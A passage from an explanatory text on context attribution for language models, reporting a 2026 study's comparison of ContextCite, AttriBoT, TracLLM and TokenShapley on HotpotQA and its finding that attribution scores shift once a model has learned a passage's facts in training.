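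Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) report figures for both kinds of method in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*. TokenShapley scores tokens by combining Shapley-style shares with a search for similar hidden states. TracLLM searches long prompts for the parts whose removal matters. The table shows their results on HotpotQA.

| Method | Top-1 drop, Llama 3 8B | Linear datamodeling score, Llama 3 8B | Top-1 drop, Qwen 3 8B | Linear datamodeling score, Qwen 3 8B |
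|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 41.7 | 0.87 | 45.2 | 0.87 |
| AttriBoT (leave-one-out) | 23.3 | 0.76 | 92.2 | 0.85 |
| TracLLM | 22.3 | 0.71 | 88.7 | 0.81 |
| TokenShapley | 0.9 | 0.12 | 3.5 | 0.12 |

TokenShapley scores far below the other methods on both measures, but Trinh and colleagues point out that the measures favor the other methods by design. The top-1 drop is almost the definition of leave-one-out, and the linear datamodeling score is close to what ContextCite optimizes. The drops are also inconsistent. ContextCite beats leave-one-out with Llama, which shouldn't be possible, because exact leave-one-out always finds the single source whose removal causes the largest drop. Approximations in AttriBoT, or differences in how the programs divide the text, probably explain part of the gap.

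Trinh and colleagues also measured whether the top-ranked passages help a model choose the right answer. Their score combined the accuracy gained from using those passages alone with the accuracy lost by removing them. With the top three passages, TokenShapley scored higher than AttriBoT on Qwen 3 8B (0.53 against 0.42) but much lower on Llama (0.13 against 0.43). These results don't show that either method is better in general.

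### When the model already knows the answer

Erasing a passage from the prompt doesn't erase its facts from the model's weights. If a language model learned in training that the bridge opened in 1932, the response might still have a probability of 0.85 with no passages. Removing both A and B would then lower the response's log-probability by only 0.06. Cohen-Wang and colleagues noted that ContextCite could give a low score to a supporting source for this reason.

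To study the effect, Trinh and colleagues controlled what three models had learned by training them further on a collection of cybersecurity documents. They then used 1,987 multiple-choice questions, each with three passages from the training documents and three from documents held back from this training. They compared each method's ranking of the passages before and after the extra training, using a measure that gives the most weight to the top ranks and equals 1 for identical rankings.

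Across four methods and three models, agreement ranged from 0.34 to 0.56. Two random rankings of six passages would have an average agreement of about 0.3, so 0.34 is barely better than chance. Scores based on the response's log-probability generally fell after training. TokenShapley's scores changed much less because they come from hidden states.

Trinh and colleagues regard this as a failure, because a passage that contains the answer still contains it after the model has learned the fact. Their criticism applies if users treat the attribution score as a measure of which passages support the response. The lower score is then misleading, and users may discard the evidence they need to check the response. But if the score is meant to measure how much the response depends on having the passage in the prompt, it should fall when the model no longer needs the passage. Further training can also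 change a model in other ways, so the new knowledge may not explain every change in the rankings.

They then tested whether the scores could reveal which passages the model had already learned. They adapted each method to label passages, assuming that the model probably knows a relevant passage if removing it has little effect. The best result was 52% correct, compared with 50% for guessing. This may be because the test used only questions that the trained model could answer without any passages, so erasing a passage need not have affected the answer, whether or not the model had learned it.

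The passages also overlapped with each other. With Qwen 3 32B, the three passages that TracLLM ranked highest provided all of the accuracy gained from the full set, but removing them lost only 44% of that gain, so the other three evidently contained much of what the model needed. A passage can therefore score near zero because it is irrelevant, because another passage repeats it, or because the model already learned its contents in training. Running the question without any passages shows whether the model can produce the response from memory. Erasing passages in groups can show whether they duplicate each other, but only for facts that the model hasn't already learned.
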